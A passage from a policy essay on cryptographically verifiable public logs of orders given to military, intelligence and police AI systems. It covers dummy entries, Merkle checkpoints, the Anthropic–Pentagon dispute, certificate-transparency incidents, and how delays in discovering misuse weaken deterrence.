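The timing of a single entry can warn a target, as in the leak inquiry. If a small country's intelligence service logs only one or two hidden orders a month, all against foreign embassies, an embassy that has just recruited a source in the defence ministry might stop meeting that source as soon as a new entry appears.

Old entries can become dangerous too, because an enemy may later get hold of other data to compare them with. Imagine that a government arrests a man it suspects of passing documents to a foreign service, and his phone shows the times of seven unexplained trips. The foreign service's public log has a new hidden entry in about one hour out of ten. If an entry appeared in the hour after every trip, the odds of a coincidence would be:

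(1/10)⁷ = 1 in 10 million

The entries looked harmless when the service published them. Taking the log offline after the arrest would not help, because other people keep copies, which is what makes a public log useful.

### The night before a strike

Suppose an air force's planners use an AI system to select and check targets, and each order to the system adds an entry with hidden contents to a public log. If the log gains about 20 entries on an ordinary night and 80 on another, an enemy watching it would have several hours' notice of a large operation, even without being able to read the entries.

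The jump would not need to be that big. If orders arrived at random around an average of 20 a night, a night with 40 or more would happen by chance only about once in 50 years. Real planning is less regular, and a training exercise could cause a false alarm, but the enemy could check the log against other signs, such as tanker aircraft leaving their bases.

| Method | What the enemy sees | Main cost |
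|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 20 entries on most nights, then 80 | The strike loses its surprise |
| Weekly batches | 140 entries in most weeks, then 200 | Outsiders wait up to a week, and a badly timed batch still gives a warning |
| Dummy entries up to a fixed total | 4,096 entries every night | The public can't count the real orders |
| Publication after 90 days | Nothing until long after the strike | The air force has 90 days to rewrite the log |

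Publishing log entries in batches hides a surge in authorizations before a strike only if no batch comes out between the surge and the strike. If the two are 12 hours apart and the air force ignores the publication schedule, a weekly batch will come out between them about 7% of the time. Planners could time strikes to avoid this, but an enemy might eventually notice that strikes never came just after a batch.

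**Dummy entries** hide a surge in authorizations completely if they bring every night up to the same total. Adding a random number of dummies is weaker, because a large enough surge would still stand out. The total has to be large enough for wartime, or planners would run out of entries and start combining many orders into one. There is no reason to set it low, because software can produce dummies with very little computing, and 4,096 entries of 512 bytes each take up about 2 megabytes a night.

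The air force might try to pass off a real order as a dummy. To prevent this, overseers should be able to open every commitment and check that each supposed dummy contains only the word "dummy".

An agency that published checkpoints but withheld the entries would still reveal a surge in authorizations, because a checkpoint normally includes the number of entries in the log. If the agency added the same number of entries every night, the count would show only how many nights the log had been running.

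Delaying publication protects the strike but gives the air force time to change the record. To guard against this, the air force could send each checkpoint immediately to a few witnesses with security clearance, such as a court and the national audit office, and publish it later. An enemy could still study old surges to learn how long the air force takes to prepare an attack. A fixed total avoids both problems because it shows no surge, so the checkpoint can be published the same night.

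### Would logging slow down a war?

This worry is reasonable because modern targeting is fast. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 attack on Iran, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. They had help from the Maven Smart System, a US military intelligence and command platform that runs on software from the company Palantir.

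A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Beshane's prototype log, described earlier, could save 1,000 orders to disk in about four seconds, so the computers would keep up easily. Officers might fall behind when filling in the entries. If each entry took a minute, 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours, though several officers could share the work and the targeting software could fill in most of the fields.

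A broken connection is a more serious problem because, if the gateway blocks every order that lacks proof of logging, an enemy who jams a base's communications could also stop its AI system from working. The base would therefore need its own log on site, which could issue receipts during the outage and send out its checkpoints afterwards. Until the connection returned, anyone who controlled the local machines could rewrite the record, so two separate commands should each run a local log. Missile defence allows only seconds to react, so commanders would have to log a standing permission in advance, and readers of the log would learn little about any single use of it.

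It is also unclear how much a lost minute matters outside such emergencies. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

### Why these powers need checking most

Secrecy hides improper orders as well as proper ones, and armed forces and intelligence agencies can do more harm with an improper order than almost anyone else. A false certificate exposes somebody's email, but an improper order to a military AI system could kill people or help a commander use force against the government's opponents at home.

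Outside checks are also weak. Forethought points out that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, which the department could withdraw at any time. The executive branch keeps its evaluations of AI models classified, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Judges tend to be reluctant to interfere with military decisions during a war. In April 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend a Pentagon decision against the AI company Anthropic while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a financial loss to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The case concerned buying AI rather than a particular order, but judges are probably no more willing to interfere with a decision to strike.

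The Pentagon's policy on AI contracts adds to the case for a log. Since January 2026 it has required those contracts to permit "any lawful use". If the law is the main limit on what officers may do with AI, someone outside the chain of command must be able to check whether they obeyed it.

### What Anthropic could see

AI companies are badly placed to do that checking. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

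The lawsuit made public technical details that would normally stay private. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The government version of Claude included software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the software could not block anything. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude to search Americans' messages in bulk, Anthropic would have had no technical way to find out.

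A missile strike on 28 February killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played. Amodei also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. A log of orders to the targeting system could at least have shown investigators whether anyone had asked it about that building, and if so, who.

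Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how armed forces use their systems, because the Pentagon held such questions against Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Pentagon then cited those questions as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had already told the department that it did not object to the use.

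In August the California court set aside one version of the label, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second version, issued under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble motives but held that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. This reasoning is compatible with the California court's finding that Anthropic has no control over a model already in use.

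On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon has replaced Claude. In September, an official told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that staff using Maven now had models from OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Because several companies supply models to one platform, none of them could keep a complete record of the orders,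 even if the Pentagon allowed it.

### Can other suppliers see more?

How much a supplier can see of its model's use depends on where the model runs. Under its Pentagon agreement, described earlier, OpenAI runs safety software on the cloud servers that host its models. The software includes classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, which OpenAI says let it verify for itself that the military respects its limits. The agreement does not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new one.

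If this description is accurate, OpenAI can screen military prompts in a way that Anthropic could not. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account to rely on. Amodei, who runs a rival company, reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

Even a supplier that can screen prompts may not be allowed to keep them. Zero-data-retention terms, which are common in government contracts, let the supplier's computers process a prompt but not store it afterwards. A classifier could flag the order to search the journalists' records as it arrived, but an investigator who asked the supplier about it a month later would find no record of it.

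A contract could let the supplier delete the order but keep a cryptographic commitment to it. If the government later produced its own copy, the supplier could check whether that copy matched the order it had received. The government might still refuse such a contract, since even a list of commitments would show when and how often it had used the system.

A simpler approach might be to send the risk scores from Claude's government version to an inspector with security clearance. Software on the classified network was already recording which prompts looked dangerous, so the department could have shared the scores this way without giving the supplier any access.

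### What secret agencies already publish

Intelligence agencies sometimes argue as if any disclosure were dangerous, but several governments already publish parts of what they do.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's spy agencies, publishes yearly statistics on surveillance. One programme, Section 702, collects the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate warrant for each person. The office reported 89,138 targets in 2013 and 268,590 in 2023. An enemy can learn little from a yearly total that large, but it shows the public that the number of targets tripled in ten years.

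The same statistics show why the unit of counting matters. In 2013 a single court order covered all 89,138 targets, so a log that listed only orders would have gained one entry.

Totals don't show which searches were improper, so the public has depended on the opinions of the secret foreign intelligence surveillance court to learn that. A 2015 law requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and release as much of them as it can. In May 2023 the government published a redacted opinion from April 2022, which described how an FBI analyst had searched Section 702 data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, supposedly to look for foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign links to justify the search.

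This was very close to valid-key misuse, because the analyst had legitimate access to the data. Reviewers with security clearance found the problem by examining the search itself. The public learned about it more than a year after the court did, and no one has shown that the disclosure helped a foreign spy.

The British government tried to keep even the existence of a case secret. Apple had challenged the government's power to issue technical capability notices, which are secret orders requiring companies to maintain the means of handing over customers' data. On 7 April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the "bare details" could be public, which were little more than the names of the parties and the legal power in dispute. The tribunal would not confirm or deny press reports about what the notice required. The ruling is a useful precedent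 for publishing the issuer and legal basis of a secret order, but a limited one, because newspapers had already been reporting on the notice for two months.

The EU's AI Act is more cautious. It creates a public database of high-risk AI systems but puts those used for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section omit the description of a system's inputs and operating logic that public entries include. Like the US inventories, the database lists systems but does not record the orders given to them.

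Declassification dates are another compromise. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, a US official who classifies information must set a date or event for releasing it. The default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. Historically valuable records normally become public automatically after 25 years, with exceptions such as the identities of human sources. An order given to an AI system in 2026 could therefore stay secret until 2051 or later. Disclosure that late would help historians, but nobody could rely on it to remove an official still in office.

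### Four levels of disclosure

Agencies could choose among four broad options. The reactions in the table are guesses based on what each group has accepted or opposed in the past.

| Option | Who would probably accept it | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | Journalists and civil liberties groups | Armed forces and intelligence agencies, for any current operation |
| Hidden entries with public checkpoints | Courts and some police forces, which already work with sealed orders | Agencies whose timing or numbers are secret, unless dummies hide both |
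| Restricted log for legislators and judges | Most legislators, and agencies that already brief them in secret | Campaigners who distrust secret oversight, and agencies that fear leaks |
| Statistics only | Agencies that already publish them | Anyone trying to find a particular improper order |

No single option suits every order. General rules can often be public in full. The Pentagon published its "any lawful use" policy, and OpenAI published part of its contract, apparently without endangering any operation. A standing permission that lets an AI system search citizens' phone records could often be published in full too, because it describes a general power without identifying any target.

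Hidden entries are a reasonable choice for domestic surveillance. The number of orders is usually less sensitive there than in war, and most of the people affected are citizens who may eventually have a right to know. Each entry could show the issuer's role, the legal basis and the date the seal ends, much like Smith's cover sheet for court orders.

For military operations and foreign espionage, the best option is a restricted log with padded public checkpoints and a yearly total. Publishing only the total would be easier for the agencies, but they would have sole control of the underlying orders and could delete the worst ones before an inquiry, then adjust the total to match.

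The usefulness of a restricted log depends on who reads it. At 20 real orders a night, the air force in the example would log about 7,300 a year. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in roughly four months, so a committee with a few trained staff could manage. In a war with hundreds of orders a day, the committee would struggle and would need software to choose which ones to read. At least one reader should come from the opposition.

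### Proving that a secret log was not rewritten

Legislators who read a secret log normally have to trust the agency that hands it over. Public checkpoints let them check it.

Each night, the agency's software pads the log to the fixed total of 4,096 entries, builds a Merkle tree over that night's entries and publishes a checkpoint containing the signed root, *R*. The root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the orders. Newspapers, universities and foreign archives can keep copies. Each checkpoint also includes the hash of the previous one, so the agency can't later replace one night's entries without changing every checkpoint that follows.

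Two years later, a committee asks for the entries from 1 March. The agency hands over a copy, and the committee's software calculates its root, *R′*:

*R′* = *R*: the entries are the ones the agency had on 1 March

*R′* ≠ *R*: the agency has changed, removed or added something

The committee must get the root *R* from one of the public copies, not from the agency, because the agency could supply a false root that matches a false log.

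If a judge is allowed to see only one of the orders, the agency supplies that order, the random number that opens its commitment, and an inclusion proof. For a log of 4,096 entries, the proof contains 12 hashes (384 bytes) and reveals nothing about the other 4,095 entries.

If the roots don't match, the agency could claim that the committee members' software made a mistake, and members usually can't discuss what they have read. The agency should therefore have to sign the root of every copy it hands over. Two different signed roots for the same night would prove the fraud, as with a split view, and a committee member could publish both without revealing a word of any order. The law should explicitly protect members who do so.

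The agency could also refuse to open an entry. If nobody can open it, even with the court's copy of the random number, overseers should treat it as a real order that the agency is hiding.

None of this would catch an order that the agency never logged, so the gateway would still be needed. But suppose the interior ministry had tried to keep its order out of the public log by asking an intelligence service to search the journalists' phone records. The public would see only a 32-byte root for 1 March. A committee member could open the entry behind it, find 40 phone numbers and ask whose they were.

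## How late would misuse be found, and what is late discovery worth?

A committee member who opened the secret log after two years would learn about a search that took a few minutes one morning in March. By then the ministry would long since have found out who had been talking to the press. Discovery that late may still be worth something, but how much depends on the delay, which has three parts:

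delay = publishing + noticing + responding

Stopping misuse through a public log takes three steps: publishing the entry so that outsiders can read it, noticing that it is improper, and responding to stop the misuse. Seals and classification can make publishing take months or decades. Certificate logs publish entries within about a day, so they are useful for studying how long noticing and responding take. In two well-documented cases, noticing took far longer than publishing and responding.

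| Case | Publishing | Noticing | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false certificate for 1.1.1.1, issued on 24 May 2025 | Up to a day | About 100 days | 3 days |
| False certificates for jabber.ru, starting on 18 April 2023 | Up to a day | About 180 days | 2 to 3 days |

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that tells millions of devices where to find websites. Someone impersonating this service could see which sites people looked up and send them to false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission. All twelve were in public logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

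Fina cancelled five of the certificates within about half an hour. The one it issued on 24 May 2025 lasted much longer. A post on the technology forum Hacker News made the first public mention on 1 September, about 100 days later. Cloudflare then received two reports through its security reporting channel, and its staff misjudged both. They reacted on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare alerted it, and Fina had cancelled the last one by the next morning.

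Cloudflare should have noticed first, because it runs a certificate log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. It admits to three failures. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. It also lacked a good filter for alerts about its own names, and it had too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

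Fina missed the problem too. Perincic explains in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates* that the certificates were internal tests, and that Fina's audits had focused on certificates ordered by customers. The day after Zhang's post, other readers of the same mailing list found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for an address assigned to Oracle. The evidence was already public, and people found it within hours of learning which authority to check.

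Fina says it destroyed the private keys and never used the certificates outside its own systems. Cloudflare cannot verify this, though it found no sign of an attack. It calls the discovery lucky because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log. If somebody had noticed the certificate of 25 September 2024 within a week, Fina might never have issued the ten that followed.

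### The jabber.ru interception

The second case was probably deliberate. Jabber.ru is an old Russian chat service that rents servers in Germany. On 16 October 2023 its administrator saw a warning about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was current. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that somebody had placed a machine between the service and its users, and that this machine used its own valid certificates to decrypt their traffic.

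The public logs contained six false certificates, the earliest from 18 April. ValdikSS confirmed 90 days of interception, starting on 21 July, and thinks it may have lasted six months. A monitoring service could have emailed the operators on the first day, but instead they found out because the interceptor forgot to renew a certificate.

Nobody has proved who did it. ValdikSS assumes that German police ordered the two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, to set up a lawful wiretap. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that neither company nor the German government had explained the incident when asked. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Messaging Service Wiretap Discovered through Expired TLS Cert* (2023) considered a break-in at the hosting companies much more likely. If it was a lawful wiretap, an attentive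 operator would have exposed it within a day, which is the kind of exposure police and intelligence agencies fear from a public log of orders.

Small operators have a reasonable excuse for not watching the logs. Snikket, another chat provider, wrote in *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) that it knew of no monitoring tool that met its needs. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* adds that the main alert service probably costs too much for many volunteers. Many website owners pay others to watch the logs, and *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes a way for these owners to verify the alerts they receive.

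A hired monitor can also fail. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that monitors cannot be sure they have downloaded every certificate, so a false one may go unnoticed in a log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proposes a system of receipts that could show a monitor was at fault if it stayed silent about a false certificate. Customers could then test their monitors at random or have several monitors check one another.

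### Who would watch orders to AI systems?

Cloudflare and jabber.ru were slow to check the logs, but when they did, they could immediately tell which certificates were false. The journalists in the ministry example could not recognize misuse this way because the public entry leaves out their phone numbers, so someone with less at stake would have to suspect it for them.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, can look for misuse in an agency's files, but their independence has proved fragile. President Trump fired the inspectors general of 18 agencies on one night in January 2025 (Cornett, 2025, *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*). The inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, was fired on 11 February, one day after warning that staff cuts had put $489 million of food at risk. The timing does not prove a motive, but staff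 in inspector general offices told a Senate committee that they now feared dismissal.

These offices are also doing less. According to Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), cabinet departments' watchdogs issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than their average for 2020 to 2024. By May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The offices' half-yearly reports for the preceding period took 106 days to reach the public, twice as long as before. A 43-day government shutdown probably explains part of this delay, and publication times have since returned to normal. Offices that are losing staff are unlikely to volunteer to read 200 AI orders a day.

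Congress could create a new body to read the logs, but the president may be able to remove its members. In early 2025 Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance. They sued, arguing that the removals would "starve Congress of the information it needs", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In May a judge ruled that the removals were unlawful and warned that unlimited power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

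The D.C. Circuit (2025) let the removals stand during the appeal, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). The same day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve official whom Trump had tried to fire, but only on the narrow ground that she should have had a chance to argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Relying only on readers who work in the executive branch would therefore be unwise in the United States, whatever protection the law appears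 to give them.

Legislators are safer from dismissal, but those in the majority may belong to the minister's party. Opposition members have more reason to investigate but less power to do so. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees inspectors general, published a report on what the fired inspectors had achieved, but a minority usually can't force an agency to answer questions. Legislators also have little time to read logs, so they would depend on staff.

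Judges are the hardest to remove, but they normally wait for somebody to bring a case, and the journalists can't sue over a search they have never heard of. Litigation is also slow. The two board members sued in February 2025, and 16 months later the Supreme Court had decided only the related case. A court that must approve each order within 48 hours avoids both problems.

Reporters don't depend on the ministry for their jobs and can publish what they find, but they can't compel anyone to explain it. The Record got no explanation from the hosting companies or the German government, and a reporter who asked the ministry about an order for 40 phones might get none either. Reporters and volunteers also can't be relied on to check regularly. One curious person exposed Fina, but nobody had a duty to look, which may be why it took 100 days.

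AI readers could remove much of the delay, since they can read every entry within minutes of publication, but people would still need to follow up. Suppose there are 200 orders a day and one in 10,000 is improper, which means one every 50 days. If an AI reader catches 90% of improper orders and wrongly flags 2% of proper ones, it will raise four false alarms a day, or more than 200 for each improper order it finds. A small team could handle four a day. But if the same software read all 500,000 of the ministry's daily prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it, much as Cloudflare's noisy alerts went unused.

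An AI reader's access to information matters as much as how well it reads. From the public entry, it could detect that the search was unusually large or came a week after an embarrassing news story. With access to the sealed list, it could look up the numbers and recognise that they belong to a newsroom. An AI reader can't be fired, but whoever runs it can switch it off or change its instructions, so several organisations should run different ones. Overseers could also plant a few orders they know to be improper and check which readers flag them.

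None of these readers is good enough alone. A workable arrangement might let AI readers sort the entries, give an independent court or audit office a legal duty to answer their alerts within a day or two, and keep the log public in case that office fails. The duty to answer is important because correct reports don't always lead to action. Cloudflare had two correct reports before it acted on a third.

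### Delay and deterrence

A simple formula shows how delay weakens a log's deterrent effect. The threat of punishment deters misuse if:

*p* × *S* × *d*ᵀ > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of discovery, *S* the penalty, *T* the delay in years and *B* the official's gain, in the same units as the penalty. The yearly discount, *d*, accounts for people caring less about a penalty the further away it is. If *d* is 0.9, a penalty next year matters 90% as much as one today.

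As an illustration with invented numbers, let *p* = 0.5, *S* = 50, *d* = 0.9 and *B* = 10. With a delay of one year:

0.5 × 50 × 0.9 = 22.5

This is more than 10, so the threat works. With a delay of ten years:

0.5 × 50 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 8.7

This is less than 10, so the official goes ahead. The tipping point is just under nine years.

The formula so far assumes that somebody will still be able to impose the penalty, but misuse can remove the people who would do so. An official who reads journalists' phone records may find material for blackmailing a judge, or may help the minister win an election and replace the head of the audit office. The last column of the table assumes a 20% chance each year that misuse will prevent punishment in this way.

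| Delay | Expected penalty | Expected penalty if those who would punish may be removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| 1 year | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| 3 years | 18.2 | 9.3 |
| 5 years | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| 25 years | 1.8 | Almost 0 |

With that risk added, the tipping point falls from almost nine years to less than three. A log whose entries stay secret for 25 years deters almost nobody, even if the misuse is certain to be discovered eventually.

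A delay of 100 days reduces deterrence very little. A 180-day seal on the ministry's order also has little effect, since in this example it still leaves an expected penalty of 23.7 before allowing for removal. Designers can therefore let a log keep an investigation secret for half a year and still discourage a dishonest official, but victims may suffer most of the harm in those months.

Late discovery does far less to deter a coup, because the gain is enormous and success would remove nearly everyone who could punish the plotters. If they think they have a 60% chance of success, the one-year figure of 22.5 drops to 9, and they would probably value power at far more than 10. A log is more useful against a plot's early steps, such as a new standing permission that lets one commander's AI system control another unit's drones, because the courts and the legislature can still act then.

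The formula also doesn't capture how people weigh penalties. It treats a 50% chance of a year in prison as equal to a 5% chance of ten years, but many people would not. An official who believes that the journalists are endangering the country may not consider the penalty at all. One who expects to leave office soon may discount the future much more steeply. At *d* = 0.5, a two-year delay reduces the expected penalty to 6.25.

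Governments may also fear embarrassment more than any formal penalty. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* argues that a higher risk of detection discourages states from attacks like the one on XMPP.ru, because states dislike attention to their spying. This is plausible, but it rests on the author's judgment rather than on measurement.

### Penalties that people believe in

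Discovered misuse may go unpunished. If only 40% of discovered cases led to a penalty, the one-year figure would fall from 22.5 to 9, and the threat would no longer deter misuse. Certificate authorities have good reason to take the threat of a penalty seriously, because browser makers have imposed one several times.

In June 2024 Google (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a well-known American authority, from 12 November. Seven months after the announcement, Entrust (2025) sold its public certificate business to a competitor, saying it wanted to concentrate on other security products. Google next took the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. In July 2026 Chrome reported a violation at another authority,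 Firmaprofesional (2026), which accepted a cut-off date of 30 September and said it would ask browsers to remove its main certificate.

Browser makers can credibly threaten to drop a certificate authority because they don't need a court's permission and because the damage would be limited, since the authority's customers can get certificates elsewhere.

The logs help limit the damage further. In the Chunghwa and Netlock case, Chrome checks the date on a certificate's log receipt and rejects the certificate if that date is after the cut-off. It still accepts older certificates, so websites that already have one can keep using it until it expires.

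Still, removal is slow and uncommon. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary on the Chunghwa and Netlock decision, says that a single incident rarely leads to removal but a long series of failures usually does. Chrome, Firefox and Apple had never trusted Fina, so they had nothing to withdraw. Fina's own incident report lists new procedures, staff training and an extra external audit as the consequences. Certificate authorities sometimes miss even routine deadlines. Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's own certificate authority, acknowledged that it had failed to cancel some faulty certificates within the required five days.

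For AI orders, the organisation that runs the checking gateway could serve the same role as the browser. If the phone companies or a records agency ran it, they could refuse further orders from the official who misused a key. They could do this within hours, without waiting for a trial.

The comparison doesn't hold for a whole ministry, because a website can switch to another certificate authority but a country has only one interior ministry. Refusing all its orders would also stop searches for kidnappers. Ministers know this, so they would not believe the threat. A threat to cancel one official's key, or to suspend the leak inquiries unit's right to make urgent searches, would be more credible. As with Chrome's cut-off dates, orders already in the log could stay in force so that honest investigations were not interrupted. The decision should belong to a court or another body whose members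 the minister can't dismiss.

Long seals create another problem for ordinary criminal penalties, because the time limit for prosecution might run out before anyone can read the order. The law could avoid this by starting the time limit on the day the order becomes public.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The value of finding misuse quickly depends on what the order did.

| Order to an AI system | If discovered after a day | If discovered after 100 days |
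|---|---|---|
| Stop a family's benefits | A late payment repairs most of the damage | The family may have lost its home |
| Freeze a charity's bank account | The charity has missed a few payments | The charity may have closed |
| Search journalists' phone records | The ministry knows the source, but a court could still protect the source's job | The source may have lost the job, and other sources may have stopped talking |
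| Strike a building | People are dead | People are dead, and more strikes may have followed |

When misuse cuts people off from their benefits or bank accounts, the harm builds up over time and money can repair much of it, so finding the misuse even a day earlier is worth a lot. A public log with attentive readers would do the most good in these cases. It would also help that victims notice when their money stops.

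Misuse that reveals information is harder to undo. Cancelling a false certificate stops further spying but doesn't erase what the spy has already read. ValdikSS advised jabber.ru's users to treat all their communications from the six months as compromised. Similarly, a court could order the ministry to delete the phone records, but the minister would still remember the source's name, so compensation may be the best remedy left.

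Late discovery of a deadly strike can still help to convict the person who ordered it, change the rules and prevent another strike, but it can't help the people who were killed. For orders like this, any protection has to come before the AI system acts.

### Slowing an order down

Website owners can already prevent some false certificates instead of discovering them later. An owner can publish a rule naming the one customer account that may obtain certificates for the site, and certificate authorities must check the rule before issuing one. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* concludes that, on the known facts, such a rule would have stopped the attack on jabber.ru. The defence is incomplete because a government might force the company that manages the site's address records to change the rule. Still, *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a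 discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, rightly calls log monitoring reactive and these rules proactive.

One way for a gateway to add a similar step for orders to AI systems is a waiting period. The official logs the order, and the gateway holds it for, say, 24 hours so that somebody can object. This works only if somebody reads the log in that time. A one-day wait on the certificate of 24 May would have ended about 99 days before anyone noticed it. With only 200 orders a day, though, an office with one reader always on duty could read every order in time.

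Waiting makes sense for orders that do lasting harm but are seldom urgent, such as copying a whole database, deleting records or giving an AI system a new standing permission. Most leak inquiries could probably wait too, because the phone company will normally still have last month's call records the next day.

Second approvals are quicker. The gateway could refuse a sensitive order until another person also signs it, which might take minutes if that person is on call. A thief would then need two keys, and a dishonest insider would need an accomplice. A second signature would not stop a minister who appoints both signers, so the second signer should work for a different organisation, ideally a court. A busy approver might also sign everything, which planted test orders would help to reveal, as they would with AI readers.

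The gateway could also suspend officials automatically. For example, if no judge has approved the ministry's urgent search by the evening of 3 March, the gateway could stop accepting urgent orders from the official who requested it. But the AI system finished that search on 1 March, so the suspension would come too late to stop it. A better version would let the search run but keep the results encrypted until a judge approved it, so that the records would be ready but nobody at the ministry could read them before then.

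A missed deadline can trigger a suspension automatically because simple software can check it. An AI reader's suspicion can't be checked this way and should not trigger one. With four false alarms a day, a gateway that acted on every alarm would suspend about four honest officials daily. People under investigation might also learn how to set off alarms on purpose. Suspicious orders should instead go to a person who has the power to suspend them.

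All these measures can hinder an emergency response. If kidnappers are holding a child, a 24-hour wait or an approver who doesn't answer the phone could be fatal. An officer who needs the kidnappers' location immediately can't use encrypted results. Any workable system therefore needs a fast route that skips the delay, with a logged reason and an independent review soon afterwards.

Officials will be tempted to use the fast route for convenience. A log makes this fairly easy to see when it happens often. If a kidnapping unit marks 35 of its 40 orders as urgent, that is probably reasonable, but readers should ask why a leak inquiries unit does the same. Counting urgent orders is less likely to expose an official who needs the fast route only once, as in the ministry example.

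The law could reserve the route for immediate danger to life. The ministry's search would then have had to wait for a judge, because a leak to the press rarely creates such danger. The official could lie and report a kidnapping, but an invented kidnapping is easier to expose than an invented leak, because a real kidnapping leaves other records, such as a missing-person report or a parent's call to the police.
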